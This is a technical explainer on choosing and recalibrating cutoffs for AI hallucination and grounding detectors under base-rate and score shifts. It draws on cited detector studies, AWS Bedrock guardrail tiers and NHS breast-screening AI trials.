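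By this standard the invented detector fails even at the original base rate. With a cutoff of 1.0 it is right on 84% of answers, while a system that passes everything is right on 90%. Yet the detector reduces the weighted error total from 9,000 to 2,856. The two results conflict because counting correct decisions gives misses and false alarms equal weight. The F scale's poor result also depends on this equal weighting. At the 16% base rate and a cutoff of 90, it found everyone in the target group and wrongly flagged 32% of the rest, so it was better than no test if missing someone was at least 1.7 times as bad as wrongly accusing someone.

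With unequal losses, each hit reduces the total loss by nine units and each false alarm adds one, so running the check is better than doing nothing only if its precision is above 10%. This matches the earlier 10% cutoff on a calibrated probability, but it applies to the average flagged answer rather than the least certain one. For the invented detector at a cutoff of 1.0, precision falls below 10% once the base rate drops below about 2.1%.

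Above a base rate of about 37%, more than one in ten of the answers that pass the old cutoff are ungrounded, and blocking every answer would do less harm than using the check. A fixed cutoff of 1.0 is therefore useful only between the lower limit and this base rate. A cutoff that the operator resets correctly never does worse than passing or blocking every answer, because the operator can set it high enough to pass them all or low enough to block them all.

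### Keeping precision or the number of flags constant

Many operators adjust the cutoff when precision or the number of flags changes, without tracking the harm from errors. Both habits lead to poor cutoffs when the base rate shifts. The next table starts with the invented detector at a 10% base rate and a cutoff of 1.0, and shows where each habit would move the cutoff.

| What the operator holds constant | Cutoff at 2% | Cost at 2% | Cutoff at 30% | Cost at 30% |
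|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cutoff | 1.00 | 1,840 | 1.00 | 5,394 |
| Precision, at 37% | 2.17 | 1,169 | −0.59 | 5,195 |
| Share of answers flagged, at 23% | 0.79 | 2,297 | 1.64 | 10,089 |
| The cost ratio, at 9 | 1.85 | 1,108 | 0.33 | 3,876 |

Holding precision constant moves the cutoff in the right direction but too far. When 2% of answers are ungrounded, the overshoot does little harm. At 30%, precision at the old cutoff rises to 69%, and lowering the cutoff until precision returns to 37% blocks 72% of good answers. The overall result is barely better than leaving the cutoff alone.

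Flagging a constant share of answers moves the cutoff the wrong way whether ungrounded answers become rarer or more common. When they become rare, the system has to flag more good answers to fill its quota, and it does more harm than having no check. When they become common, the quota runs out and more than a third of the ungrounded answers pass. A fixed review capacity has the same effect. If staff can check only 500 answers, the operator can expect the cutoff to rise as ungrounded answers become more common, when it should fall.

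### Correcting a calibrated score

An operator whose detector reports calibrated probabilities can leave the cutoff at 0.10 and correct the probabilities for the new base rate instead. Vrieze illustrates this with one medical test used in two clinics. The test catches 87.5% of cases and wrongly flags 10% of healthy patients, so a positive result multiplies the odds of disease by 8.75. A patient who tests positive has an 8% chance of having the disease in a clinic where 1% of patients have it, and a 74% chance in a clinic where 25% do.

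The evidence from the test is the same in both clinics, and only the odds before the test differ. They are 1 to 99 in the first clinic and 1 to 3 in the second, which is 33 times higher. Multiplying the first patient's odds after the test (0.088) by 33 gives the second patient's (2.92). This conversion doesn't require knowing how accurate the test is.

The same step works for a detector. If *p* is a probability calibrated at a base rate *b*, and the base rate is now *b′*, the corrected probability *p′* satisfies

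$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{b'/(1-b')}{b/(1-b)}$$

Charles Elkan published an equivalent formula in 2001. Marco Saerens and colleagues also published one in 2002, along with a way to estimate the new base rate from unlabelled cases.

Suppose a detector calibrated on data in which 34.9% of answers are ungrounded, as in the RAGTruth test set, gives an answer a score of 0.5. If the base rate is now 10%, the base-rate odds have fallen from 0.536 to 0.111, so the correction multiplies the answer's odds of being ungrounded by 0.207. This lowers the odds from 1 to 0.207, or a probability of 0.17. The answer is probably grounded, but the bank should still block it because 0.17 is above the cutoff of 0.10.

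If the software accepts only a cutoff on the uncorrected score, the operator can invert the formula to find it. For a detector calibrated at a 10% base rate, a cutoff of 0.10 on the corrected probability is equivalent to 0.38 on the uncorrected one when the base rate falls to 2%, and to 0.03 when it rises to 30%. An operator with a Platt curve only has to add the logarithm of the odds multiplier to the intercept. For the invented detector at 2%, the intercept changes from −4.2 to −5.9 and the slope stays at 2.

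*b* should be the base rate that the score was fitted to, which may differ from the rate in the data. Rathmayr and colleagues trained their probe with balanced class weights, a common setting that gives grounded and ungrounded answers equal total weight in the fit. Its scores therefore behave roughly as if half of all answers were ungrounded. When the base rate is 10%, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of about 0.10 that the answer is ungrounded, not the 0.17 obtained by using the rate in the data as *b*.

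The formula also assumes, like all the arithmetic here, that grounded and ungrounded answers each have the same score distribution as before. This is plausible if the bank gets more questions of a kind that its model has always handled badly in the same way. It is less plausible for a better model, which may eliminate the crude errors and leave the subtle ones. Subtle errors probably get lower risk scores, and multiplying the odds by a constant cannot correct for that.

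### How much of a fall in F1 comes from the base rate

Rathmayr and colleagues' results show both effects on real answers. On the whole test set, their best probe had an AUROC of 0.894 and an F1 of 0.763 at a cutoff of 0.5. On GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo answers, of which 9.3% and 10.2% were ungrounded, F1 at the same cutoff was only 0.404 to 0.405.

An F1 of 0.40 looks like a broken detector. To see how much of the fall comes from the base rate, write F1 in terms of the hit rate *H*, the false-alarm rate *F* and the base rate *b*:

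$$F_1 = \frac{2bH}{bH + (1-b)F + b}$$

The study doesn't give *H* and *F* at this cutoff, but either can be calculated from the other using the F1 of 0.763. If the probe catches 80% of ungrounded answers, it must wrongly flag about 16% of grounded ones. If those rates stay the same and the base rate drops from 34.9% to 9.75%, the average for the two GPT models, precision falls from 73% to 35% and F1 falls to 0.49. So the base rate alone would account for about three-quarters of the fall. That share would be about two-thirds if the hit rate were 75%, and about 86% if it were 85%.

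The remainder suggests that these answers really are harder for the probe to classify. Its AUROC was 0.811 for GPT-4 and 0.824 for GPT-3.5-turbo, against 0.842 to 0.916 for the four weaker models. Differences between the models also account for part of the pooled AUROC of 0.894, which is higher than the 0.857 average of the six separate AUROCs. A probe that gives higher scores to every answer from a model that hallucinates often will rank the pooled answers better, even if it can't separate that model's good answers from its bad ones.

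The base rate explains a similar share of the fall in F1 when the researchers average the probe's score with a span classifier's. F1 falls from 0.820 on the whole test set to between 0.563 and 0.579 on answers from the two GPT models. If the hit rate is again assumed to be 80%, the change in base rate alone would lower F1 to 0.63, about three-quarters of the fall. These comparisons are rough because GPT-4 wrote only 42 ungrounded answers in the test set, so a few extra hits or misses would change its F1 noticeably.

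F1 scores from different base rates are hard to compare because the F1 from flagging every answer changes with the base rate. Flagging every answer gives a hit rate of 100% and a precision equal to the base rate *b*, so F1 is 2*b*/(1 + *b*). That is 0.52 on the whole test set and 0.18 at a base rate of 9.75%. The probe's F1 falls from 0.76 to 0.40, but its lead over flagging every answer falls only from 0.25 to 0.23, which is much less alarming.

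A low F1 also doesn't show that the cutoff is wrong, because the right cutoff depends on the relative cost of the two errors. If balanced training means that a score of 0.5 corresponds to a 10% chance that a GPT answer is ungrounded, then 0.5 is about the right cutoff for a bank with a cost ratio of 9. With the hit and false-alarm rates assumed above, the check would reduce the cost of errors from 8,775 to about 3,200 per 10,000 answers. An operator who cared equally about both errors would need a much higher cutoff.

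### A 37-fold range of base rates

*HalluScan* covers a much wider range. It tested four small models (1.5 to 3 billion parameters) on 50 questions from each of three domains and marked their answers right or wrong against reference answers. Factual errors aren't necessarily ungrounded answers, but the arithmetic is the same. The models were wrong on 2.5% of the commonsense questions, 74% of the open-domain questions and 93% of the scientific questions, which came from a benchmark built around popular misconceptions.

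The study then tuned cutoffs for F1 in each domain, applied them to all three domains, and averaged the results over six detection methods. The last row below shows the F1 of flagging everything, calculated from the base rates.

| Cutoff tuned on | F1 on commonsense (2.5% wrong) | F1 on open-domain (74%) | F1 on scientific (93%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Open-domain | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
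| Scientific | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| No tuning, flag everything | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

From this table, *HalluScan* concludes that each domain needs its own threshold, and that open-domain and scientific questions can share one because both have many errors. The last row undermines the table as evidence for either claim. Flagging every answer, without using the detectors, would have scored higher than the 0.82 and 0.85 that seem to show successful transfer. Those scores are too low even for cutoffs tuned and tested in the same domain, because the lowest possible cutoff flags everything, and a search for the highest F1 on a set of answers should do at least that well. The tuning apparently missed that cutoff.

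Random flagging could produce nearly every number in the table. Randomly flagging 92% of open-domain answers would give an F1 of 0.82, and flagging 28% would give 0.41. Only the 0.19 on commonsense answers is clearly too high for random flagging, which can't score above 0.05 there. The 0.19 is based on just five wrong answers out of 200, all from one of the four models.

The study describes the base rates as differing 37-fold, but that ratio is uncertain because the lowest rate comes from only five errors in 200. That count is compatible with a true rate from 0.8% to 5.7%, so the real ratio could be as low as 16 or above 100. Larger models would also make far fewer errors on the scientific questions.

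The recommendation to set thresholds by domain is still sound, but the cost rule, rather than this table, justifies it. For the invented detector with a cost ratio of 9, the best cutoff would be 1.73 at a base rate of 2.5% and −1.39 at 93%. The second cutoff blocks 92% of good answers and nearly all the bad ones. No cutoff will make an assistant that is wrong 93% of the time useful, so it needs to be replaced.

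Calibrating on pooled traffic can hide such differences. The self-consistency method in *HalluScan* has the model answer each question five times and measures how well the answers agree. Across the three domains, 56.5% of answers were wrong. Among the eighth of all answers with the best agreement, 36% were still wrong. If right and wrong answers had the same score distributions in every domain, the prior-odds correction would change that 36% to about 1% for a commonsense question and 85% for a scientific one. Those distributions surely differ somewhat between domains, so neither figure is exact, but using 36% for both would be much further off.

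Splitting the traffic can therefore lower costs even when the overall base rate is steady. Suppose half of the bank's questions are about opening hours and simple fees, with 2% of answers ungrounded, and half are about contract terms, with 18%. The overall rate is 10%, and a single cutoff of 1.0 costs 2,856 per 10,000 answers. With the same detector, separate cutoffs of 1.85 for the simple questions and 0.66 for the contract questions cost about 2,330, or 18% less. Separate cutoffs also remain suitable when the mix of questions changes. If contract questions rise from half of the traffic to three-quarters, the overall base rate goes from 10% to 14%, but the rate within each group stays the same, so neither cutoff has to change.

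## When the detector's scores change their meaning

In a score shift, grounded answers, ungrounded answers or both start to get different risk scores, even if the base rate stays at 10%. An unchanged cutoff of 1.0 then flags a different set of answers. Similarly, a new mammography machine can change the scores of breast-screening software.

### Three ways for the scores to move

Suppose a change raises the invented detector's average risk score for grounded answers from 0 to 1. The right response depends on what happens to the average for ungrounded answers, which was 2. In this sketch, G marks the peak of the grounded curve and U the peak of the ungrounded one. Every curve keeps a standard deviation of 1.

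| Risk score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | G | | U | | |
| Both move together | | G | | U | |
| They move differently but stay separable | | G | | | U |
| They overlap more | | G | U | | |

With 1,000 ungrounded answers in 10,000 and a cost ratio of 9, the results are:

| | AUROC | Flagged at 1.0 | Cost at 1.0 | Best cutoff | Cost at the best cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
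| Before the change | 0.92 | 23% | 2,856 | 1.0 | 2,856 |
| Both move together | 0.92 | 55% | 4,705 | 2.0 | 2,856 |
| They move differently but stay separable | 0.98 | 55% | 4,512 | 2.5 | 1,203 |
| They overlap more | 0.76 | 53% | 5,928 | 1.5 | 5,554 |

If all scores rise by 1, the detector still separates good answers from bad ones as well as before, but the old cutoff blocks half of the good ones. Raising the cutoff by 1 restores the original performance. An operator who can score the same answers before and after the change can measure the shift without labels by comparing the two sets of scores.

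If the scores of ungrounded answers rise by 2, that remedy is inadequate. Nine-tenths of the answers are grounded, so the typical score rises by about 1, and an operator who raises the cutoff by the same amount pays 1,633, or 36% more than necessary. Finding the better cutoff of 2.5 requires labelled answers, because only labels show how far the ungrounded scores moved.

If ungrounded answers stay at 2, the best cutoff reduces the cost by only 6% and leaves it almost twice as high as before the change, because moving the cutoff doesn't reduce the overlap between the two curves.

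The prior-odds correction fails in all three cases. An operator who knows that the base rate is still 10% would multiply the odds by 1 and leave the bad cutoff in place. An operator who sees only the jump in flags might conclude that the base rate had risen, and would do much worse. If the detector still worked as before, a flag rate of 53–55% would mean that 55–57% of answers were ungrounded. Correcting for that lowers the cutoff to about −0.2, when it should rise to at least 1.5. The system would then block nearly nine in ten good answers, and the cost would exceed 8,000 in every case.

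Platt scaling shows why the correction can't work. Before the change, the log-odds that an answer with score *x* is ungrounded were −4.2 + 2*x*. Afterwards they are:

- −6.2 + 2*x* if both kinds move together
- −9.7 + 3*x* if they move differently
- −3.7 + *x* if they overlap more

The prior-odds correction changes only the intercept, so it can't produce the new slopes of 3 and 1. When both kinds move together, changing the intercept is enough to correct the curve, but base rates can't be used to work out how large that change should be.

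### Bedrock's two tiers

According to Amazon's documentation, customers can shift Bedrock's grounding scores by switching the check between its two tiers, Classic and Standard. Classic lowers the score for anything in the answer that the source doesn't state, including reasonable inferences and conversational phrasing. Standard accepts both, and gives more consistent scores to differently worded answers with the same meaning.

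Suppose the fee schedule says that opening an account is free, and the assistant writes, "Good news, you won't pay anything to open one!" Classic may give that a lower score because it is chatty, while Standard should not. AWS warns that the same response can score differently in each tier and tells customers to test their thresholds on their own data before deploying a tier change. AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies* lists having thresholds that were tuned for Classic and not retested as a reason to stay on Classic.

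A customer can also change tier by accident. An update request replaces the guardrail's whole policy configuration, and if the request omits the tier setting, Bedrock returns the guardrail to Classic. An engineer who only wants to reword the message for blocked answers could switch the detector while the threshold stays at 0.7. By contrast, a request for Standard in a region that doesn't offer it fails with an error, which someone is likely to notice. Reading the configuration back after every update would catch the accidental switch.

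AWS publishes no score distributions for the two tiers, so customers can't tell from the documentation which of the three cases they will face. For a chatty assistant, falling back to Classic probably resembles the third case most, because strict scoring makes good answers look riskier, while bad ones already looked risky. In the made-up example of that case, false alarms rise from 1,428 to 4,500.

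An operator can test a new tier without labeling more answers. Changing the detector doesn't change the answers, so the labels from the original calibration remain valid. The operator can send those answers through a second guardrail on the new tier, with the action set to NONE, and refit the curve to the new scores and the old labels. AWS recommends a phased rollout that starts with noncritical workloads, which limits the damage from a bad cutoff but doesn't help the operator choose a good one.

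### Other causes

**Numerical precision.** Engineers often store a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory. Rathmayr and colleagues accidentally ran their probe at a different precision from the one they had fitted it at, and its AUROC fell by between 0.02 and 0.16. The mismatch seems to matter more than the low precision itself. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports that probes remain effective on models loaded with 4-bit weights. *DECK* (2026) compared one model's internal states at 4 and 16 bits, found them nearly identical, and got the same result after fitting a new probe at 16 bits. It didn't test the original probe on the 16-bit states, as would happen if an engineer changed the precision without refitting the detector.

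**A new generator.** Suppose the bank buys a model that writes only half as many ungrounded answers, but its errors are subtler and average a risk score of 1 instead of 2. Even with the best cutoff for the new model, the cost rises from 2,856 to about 3,700, and the number of ungrounded answers that get through rises from 159 to about 300. The bank's customers would therefore see more wrong fees.

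Some evidence suggests that better models' errors are harder to catch. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) applied probes to text from other models and found that every probe did better on answers from smaller models than from larger ones. The paper suggests that larger models state true facts that a small detector hasn't learned. This should affect a grounding check less, because it compares the answer with the passages.

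Other tests showed little loss. Rathmayr and colleagues found that leaving a generator out of their training data lowered AUROC by about 0.02. *HalluPeer* trained detectors on errors that one model had inserted and tested them on errors from two others, and F1 on its first task changed by only 0.01–0.02. But all three models followed the same instructions about what errors to make, so this shows that the detectors didn't depend on one model's style but doesn't show that they could catch subtler mistakes.

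All of those detectors take the new generator's text as input. Getting a probe to work on a different model's *activations* is much harder. In a pilot for *CHORD* (2026) with three models of about 8 billion parameters, detectors transferred this way fell to near chance.

A detector that flags an answer based on its worst claim raises more false alarms on longer answers. A new prompt that makes the assistant write more can therefore shift the scores even if the detector stays the same.

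**Another language.** In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on the internal states of four models answering factual questions. This table gives the average AUROC on questions about capitals for the detectors that read attention outputs.

| Test language | Trained on that language | Trained on English | Trained on all five languages |
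|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Hindi | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Bengali | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Urdu | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.67 |

The English-trained detectors were nearly useless in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, but labeled examples in those languages restored almost all of the lost performance. The models' internal states therefore still separated right answers from wrong ones, but differently than in English.

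Datta and colleagues explain this with an extreme version of the second case. Suppose that in English, hallucinated answers score −5 on average and correct ones 5, while in Urdu, hallucinated answers average 10 and correct ones −10, all with a standard deviation of 1. Each language is almost perfectly separable, but a cutoff from English would be wrong about nearly every Urdu answer. *CrossHallu* (2026) also found that detectors performed worse when moved between languages, in every model tested.

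*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that detects violations of written rules, a different task from grounding. Its average AUROC was 0.85 with calibration on the same source and 0.73 on sources left out of calibration. The paper reports that only the probe's direction, not its cutoff, can be reused in a new domain, and recommends resetting the cutoff for each domain.

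Calibration can make scores more comparable between subjects. *BELIEFRAG* (2026) describes a system that scores whether it has enough evidence and answers once the score passes a threshold. The median raw score differed by as much as 0.352 across six datasets. A logistic curve fitted on one dataset and applied unchanged to all six reduced that spread to 0.048. But similar medians don't prove that the probabilities are right, because the medians should differ if some datasets contain more answerable questions than others.

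### Detectors outside their training data

The most pessimistic results come from *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, September 2025), a study at Samsung's AI research centre in Warsaw. It tested five detectors that read a model's internal states. Two were published methods. ReDeEP compares how much the model draws on the passages with how much it draws on its own memory, and SAPLMA is a small classifier trained on hidden states. The other three were simple classifiers that the researchers trained themselves, one of them on features from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into more interpretable parts.

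They used three datasets: RAGTruth, Dolly and SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. These are the AUROCs for Llama 2 7B:

| Detector | Trained and tested on RAGTruth | Trained on RAGTruth, tested on SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| ReDeEP | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| SAPLMA | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Logistic regression | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Random forest | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Sparse-autoencoder classifier | 0.71 | 0.48 |

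The three simple classifiers did no better when trained on SQuAD and tested on RAGTruth, with AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.50. If those figures held for a bank's traffic, no cutoff would make the check useful.

But the first column overstates how well the detectors work. RAGTruth mixes question answering, summaries and descriptions of businesses written from structured data. Llama 2 7B hallucinated in 86% of the descriptions but in only about half of the other answers. Dubanowska and colleagues wrote a "naïve classifier" that calls every description a hallucination and everything else fine. It reached 0.71 without reading the answers, about as high as SAPLMA and slightly below ReDeEP. Within a single task, the logistic regression scored only 0.64 to 0.69. Much of the apparent collapse therefore comes from losing a shortcut unrelated to grounding.

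ReDeEP's row is even weaker evidence about transfer, because the method scored the same 0.52 in the study's ordinary SQuAD evaluation. The labels also differed between datasets. Human annotators marked unsupported words in RAGTruth, whereas a language model judged the SQuAD answers against reference answers. The main tests used small models, with at most 8 billion parameters. Dubanowska and colleagues say that new methods could change the conclusion, and that some detectors may do well on particular pairs of datasets or with a narrower definition of hallucination.

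Work from 2026 partly confirms the result. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained classifiers on a small set of neurons in five models and tested how well they transferred between six subjects. The average AUROC fell from 0.783 within a subject to 0.563 in a new one. The subjects ranged from trivia to moral judgements and flaws in code, so these shifts were much larger than most assistants will ever face. But even within question answering, neither the new probe in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) nor a plain linear one transferred reliably when trained on two datasets and tested on a third.

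Several other papers found partial transfer. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) moved a classifier from trivia to biomedical questions, where it scored 0.868, and to questions from web searches, where it scored 0.721. *TriLens* (2026) averaged 0.848 on benchmarks it hadn't trained on, compared with 0.907 on those it had. SAPLMA scored 0.678 in the same test, so the choice of detector matters. One of the benchmarks was HaluEval, whose artificial errors contain giveaways that may have raised the scores. *LatentAudit* (2026), which checks answers against retrieved passages and so comes closest to a grounding check, lost only 2–3 points of AUROC (out of 100) when moved between domains without recalibration.

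Detectors that read text instead of activations can also fail when the source changes. In *RAGScope*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a logistic regression on simple text features, such as how many of the answer's words appear in the passages. It scored 0.879 in ordinary cross-validation over six sources, but averaged 0.466, worse than guessing, when they held out each source in turn. The share of the answer's words missing from the passages, which needs no training, scored 0.644 on its own.

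On the held-out RAGTruth answers the AUROC was 0.218, so the detector usually gave good answers higher risk scores than bad ones. Reversing its scores would have given 0.782. The features still carried information, but the regression had learned a relationship that was reversed for these answers, as in the English and Urdu example. Fitting on labels from the new source corrected the direction. The average AUROC was 0.665 with 50 labelled answers per source and 0.685 with 200.

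These results show that nobody can predict from a benchmark score whether a particular detector will still work after a particular change in the data, and that a couple of hundred local labels are better evidence than a published claim of generality. They don't show that detectors are always useless on new data.

### Errors that are harder to find in some models

A new generator can lower a detector's AUROC by changing the mix of errors, even if the detector treats each kind of error as before. *The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, Pranav A and colleagues, 2026) studied detectors that ask a model the same question several times and treat disagreement as a warning. Asked what sport Masahito Noto plays, one model answered baseball three times, though the reference answer is football. The paper calls repeated errors like this "Ghost" errors. Asked who composed *The Mission*, the same model gave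 three different wrong answers, which the paper calls a "Flickering" error.

Across four models and three sets of factual questions, disagreement separated varying errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.80–0.96. For repeated errors, the AUROC was 0.34–0.55, which is about chance or worse. Part of this gap follows from the definition of the groups, because disagreement was used both to sort the errors and to detect them. Darshan and colleagues therefore kept the two groups fixed but detected errors by how much whole responses differed in wording and in meaning. The gap shrank to 0.08–0.29 but remained in all twelve combinations of model and dataset.

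The share of repeated errors ranged from 16% to 77%, depending on the model and dataset. It also differed between models on the same questions. On 181 of the 347 questions that the models LLaDA and Dream both got wrong, LLaDA repeated one wrong answer while Dream's answers varied. The reverse happened on only 17.

The overall AUROC is an average of the AUROCs for the two kinds of error, weighted by their shares. If *g* is the share of repeated errors,

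$$\text{AUROC} = g \times \text{AUROC}_{\text{repeated}} + (1-g) \times \text{AUROC}_{\text{varying}}$$

On trivia questions, repeated errors made up 77% of LLaDA's mistakes and 30% of Dream's. Disagreement detected repeated errors about equally well in both models and detected varying errors better in LLaDA, but the formula gives overall AUROCs of 0.61 for LLaDA and 0.77 for Dream. An operator who replaced Dream with LLaDA would see the detector get much worse, entirely because a larger share of LLaDA's errors are repeated.

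The exact shares depend on the test used to decide whether two answers are the same. A stricter test based on entailment moved 15–47% of the errors to the other group and lowered the share of repeated errors everywhere. The study covers factual questions without source passages, so its numbers don't carry over to grounding checks. But the averaging formula applies to any detector and any two kinds of error. For example, a bank could use it for wrong numbers and invented conditions if it labels the two separately.

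### Telling the cases apart

After any change, the operator can compare the AUROC, the calibration curve and the share of answers flagged at the old cutoff with their earlier values. The operator can reuse the old labelled answers to check a new detector version, but has to label new answers for a new generator, language or subject.

The flag rate can be measured without labels, so it is the first thing to check. At a cutoff of 1.0, the invented detector flags 16% of grounded answers and 84% of ungrounded ones, so a base-rate shift alone can only produce a flag rate between those two figures. A flag rate outside that range means the scores have changed.

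A flag rate inside the range is only weak evidence that the detector's scores have kept their meaning. If the average score of ungrounded answers fell from 2 to 1 and the scores of grounded answers did not change, misses would rise from 159 to 500. The flag rate would fall only from 23% to 19%, because ungrounded answers are a small part of the traffic.

The AUROC would reveal that change, given enough labels. *SIFT* (2026), which is about checking whether a model's written reasoning is faithful, advises measuring AUROC weekly on a held-out test set and raising an alert if it drops by more than 0.05. With 20 ungrounded answers among 200, chance can move the invented detector's measured AUROC by about 0.06 in either direction, so such an alert would often be false. With 200 ungrounded answers among 2,000, the margin is about 0.02. The test answers also have to be recent, because a fixed set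 can reveal a change in the detector but not in the generator.

| AUROC | Refitted calibration curve | At the old cutoff | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same slope, new intercept | Flag rate changes, but hit and false-alarm rates don't | Base-rate shift | Apply the prior-odds correction |
| Same | Same slope, new intercept | Hit and false-alarm rates both rise or both fall | All scores moved together | Move the cutoff by the same amount |
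| Same or higher | New slope | Flag rate may or may not change | Good and bad answers moved differently | Refit the whole curve and derive a new cutoff |
| Lower | Usually a flatter slope | Flag rate may or may not change | More overlap | Set the best cutoff for now and look for a better detector |
| Below 0.5 | Negative slope | Hit rate below the false-alarm rate | Reversed ranking | Check for a flipped scale, then refit |

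Real changes often combine several rows of the table. A new generator will usually change both the base rate and the scores, and refitting the curve on a random sample of new answers accounts for both. The operator should also compare AUROCs within each type of question, since the pooled AUROC can rise or fall with the mix of types, as it did on RAGTruth.

A detector can still be worth running after its AUROC falls. In the third invented case, the cost is 9,000 with no check and 5,554 with the best cutoff. The bank should therefore raise its cutoff to 1.5 and keep the weakened detector running until it has a replacement.

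## How breast screening programmes reset AI cutoffs

Breast screening programmes have been dealing with score shifts for several years and publish their findings. In their trials, an AI system gives each mammogram a risk score, and the system would call the woman back for further tests if the score passes a cutoff. Only around 1% of screens lead to a cancer diagnosis, so bad cases are much rarer than in the bank's traffic, but the two kinds of error and the arithmetic of the cutoff are the same.

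### Two readers and a recall limit

In the UK, two trained readers examine every screening mammogram. If they disagree, a third reader or a panel decides whether to recall the woman for more images and perhaps a biopsy. Radiologists call this step arbitration. Some services also arbitrate cases in which both readers favour recall.

Recalling every woman flagged by either reader would catch more cancers, but it would also include both readers' false alarms. Arbitration removes many of them. *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting* (2024) reports that readers at a unit in Northern Ireland disagreed about 815 women in two years. Arbitrators recalled 312 of these women, and 40 had cancer.

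A screening programme learns about its false alarms within weeks, but counting its misses takes years because it has to wait for interval cancers. These are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result but before the next screen, which in the UK is three years later. Not every interval cancer is a reader's mistake, because some were not visible on the earlier mammogram.

Health authorities set limits on the recall rate, the share of screened women called back. In England, the *NHS Breast screening programme screening standards* require services to recall fewer than 9% of women at a first screen and fewer than 4% at later ones, with more ambitious targets of 7% and 3%. Northern Ireland uses the same limits for first screens, and HSCNI's *BSP Annual Report 2023 24* (2026) gives an actual rate of 5.1%.

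First screens have a higher limit partly because they find more cancers and partly because they are harder to read. Farber, Houssami and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.2 million digital screens in New South Wales in *The impact of the BreastScreen NSW transition from film to digital mammography*. Readers found cancer at 1.6 times the rate at first screens as at later ones (8.9 versus 5.7 per 1,000 screens), but recalled women at 2.7 times the rate (13.0% versus 4.9%). Much of the remaining difference is probably because first screens have no earlier image to show that a suspicious patch has been there unchanged for years. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports that arbitrators in an Aberdeen trial dismissed 1,290 of the AI's flags, more than half of them because earlier mammograms showed no notable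 change.

The limits influence what readers do. *Breast Consolidated Standards*, a draft of earlier English standards, has limits of 10% for first screens and 7% for later ones. After the limits fell in April 2021, a unit in Gateshead began to arbitrate every recall, even when both readers agreed. Compared with 2018–19, its recall rate fell from 7.1% to 4.6% at first screens and from 3% to 2.1% at later ones, and its cancer detection rate did not fall. The unit couldn't separate the effect of the new limits from that of the extra arbitration.

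A recall limit works like the cap on false alarms described earlier. It does not limit how many cancers a service misses, so a service could meet it by recalling nobody. Programmes therefore also track cancer detection and interval cancers.

### Old cutoffs in London clinics

The fullest account of resetting an AI cutoff comes from a Google and NHS study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested a Google system meant to replace the second reader. They first ran it on mammograms of 115,973 women from five UK services, nearly all from 2015 and 2016, and followed each woman's records for up to 39 months.

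Researchers chose a cutoff for each service using a separate set of older mammograms, aiming for the highest hit rate that was practical for that service. The AI then caught 54.1% of cancers and recalled 6.5% of women, while the first reader caught 43.7% and recalled 5.5%.

Those hit rates look low because they include interval cancers and cancers that appeared only at the next screen, three years later. The same AI with the same cutoffs has a hit rate of 91.3% if we count only the cancers found at the original screen.

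The live trial ran at 12 sites in two London services between November 2023 and February 2024 and included 9,266 women. The AI scored every mammogram in silent mode, meaning nobody acted on the results. Staff set the first cutoffs from the historical data, reviewed them after about two weeks and then raised them.

| | Service 1, first cutoff | Service 1, after reset | Service 2, first cutoff | Service 2, after reset |
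|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 1,358 | 1,862 | 2,320 | 3,726 |
| AI recall rate | 11.3% | 6.7% | 12.3% | 10% |
| First reader's recall rate | 3.8% | 4.7% | 5.3% | 4.7% |
| Gap, in percentage points | 7.5 | 2.0 | 7.0 | 5.3 |

Staff used the recall rate as a stand-in because they did not yet know which women had cancer. Even if they had known every diagnosis, there would have been too few cancers to measure the hit rate. The whole trial found 73 cancers, and probably fewer than 30 of them were among the 3,678 women screened before the reset. Measuring the recall rate takes far less data. With 1,358 women, the first service's rate of 11.3% was accurate to within about 1.7 points.

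Healthy women's scores must have risen, because cancer was too rare to explain the jump in recalls. In the historical test, the AI flagged about 91% of cancers found at screening and 6% of other women. At those rates, more than 6% of the women would have needed to have cancer to produce a recall rate of 11.3%. The trial found cancer in 0.8%.

The AI still ranked mammograms well. Its AUROC, measured for each breast separately, was 0.98 in both the historical data and the live trial. With only 73 cancers, that figure could vary by about 0.02 by chance, but a serious loss of discrimination would have been visible. The scores had shifted without making the ranking noticeably worse, and a new cutoff can correct that kind of shift.

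For the reset, Kelly and colleagues aimed to keep the AI's recall rate no more than two percentage points above the first reader's and the predicted number of arbitrations below 2.5 times the number with human readers alone. The limit on arbitrations protects staff time. In the historical data, replacing the second reader with the AI would have cut total reading time by 32% but raised the number of arbitration readings from 7,740 to 12,408.

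The first service only just met the recall target, partly because its first readers recalled more women in the second period. If their recall rate had stayed at 3.8%, the AI's rate of 6.7% would have been nearly a percentage point too high. The second service missed the target by 3.3 points, or about 120 women. A rise in cancers can't explain the miss, because even if all 50 of that service's cancers had fallen in the second period, they would have made up only 1.3% of the women screened. Kelly and colleagues note that human readers had become more selective since the historical data, especially at this service, which makes a target tied to their recall rate harder to meet.

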